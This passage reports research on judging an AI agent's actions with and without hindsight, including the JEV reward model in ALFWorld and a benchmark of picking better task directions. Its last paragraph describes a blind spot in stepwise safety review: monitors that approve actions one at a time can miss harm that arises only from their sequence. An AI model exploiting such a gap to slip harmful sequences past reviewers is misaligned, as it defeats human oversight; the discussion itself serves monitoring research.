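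In the run with the mug, a model called JEV scored each action on whether it had helped. Given only the prefix, it scored the premature placement of the cold mug at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. With hindsight, the placement fell to 0.60 and opening the microwave rose to 0.76. The later steps showed that the mug had to come out again and that the microwave was necessary.

Showing JEV the whole run was useful only when the question was about individual actions. When JEV judged whether each action had helped, actions that completed part of the task scored 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it judged whether the task would succeed, the difference was only 0.05. Every action in a run leads to the same final result, so knowing that result gives little basis for scoring the actions differently.

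Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores as extra rewards to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how many ALFWorld tasks the trained agent completed.

| What JEV saw | Asked whether the task would succeed | Asked whether the action helped |
|---|---|---|
| Run up to the action | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Whole run | 69.3% | 82.9% |

JEV completed only 42.9 per cent of tasks when it chose the actions itself, whereas training with rewards for the outcome alone had reached 72.8 per cent in an earlier study. It did especially badly on tasks with a necessary order, because it tended to skip to the easier part, such as putting down the mug. In 116 situations where the object still needed cleaning, heating or cooling, JEV gave the necessary steps a probability of only 14.6 per cent. When Liu and colleagues removed the placement from the goal, that figure rose to 77.6 per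 cent. JEV could therefore identify the right step but didn't choose it when an easier one was available.

These experiments used tasks of at most 30 actions and took rewards from only one model. Judging actions in hindsight can also mislead, because a single run shows what followed an action but not what would have followed a different one. An unwise action can look helpful if it happened to turn out well.

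Pan and colleagues deal with this partly by comparing runs. They looked for points where two attempts at the same programming or research task reached an equivalent position and then took different directions, one of which led to a better result. They added cases in which an agent abandoned one direction and later succeeded with another. For each of 502 such points, they hid everything that came afterwards and asked models to pick the better direction. They labelled the better direction from one outcome per direction, so luck can affect some labels, but reviewers who had seen the outcomes and expressed a preference agreed with 170 of the 172 labels they judged.

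Without hindsight, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. Across 14 models, the average was 62.3 per cent when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0 per cent, no better than guessing, when the deciding evidence appeared only after substantial further work. Pan and colleagues had made the questions harder by discarding any that all their judge models could answer from the wording alone. More reasoning hardly helped. From the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 points and that of the related GPT-5.6 Luna rose by 2.2. Reasoning greatly extended the running sums in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where the model already had all the information it needed, but it can't replace evidence that only later work will produce.

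The same limit applies to safety review. A reviewer who approves each action separately can miss harm that arises only from the sequence. Reviewing the whole run afterwards can reveal this harm, but too late to prevent it, so a system that has to block actions as the agent works must judge them from what has happened so far.
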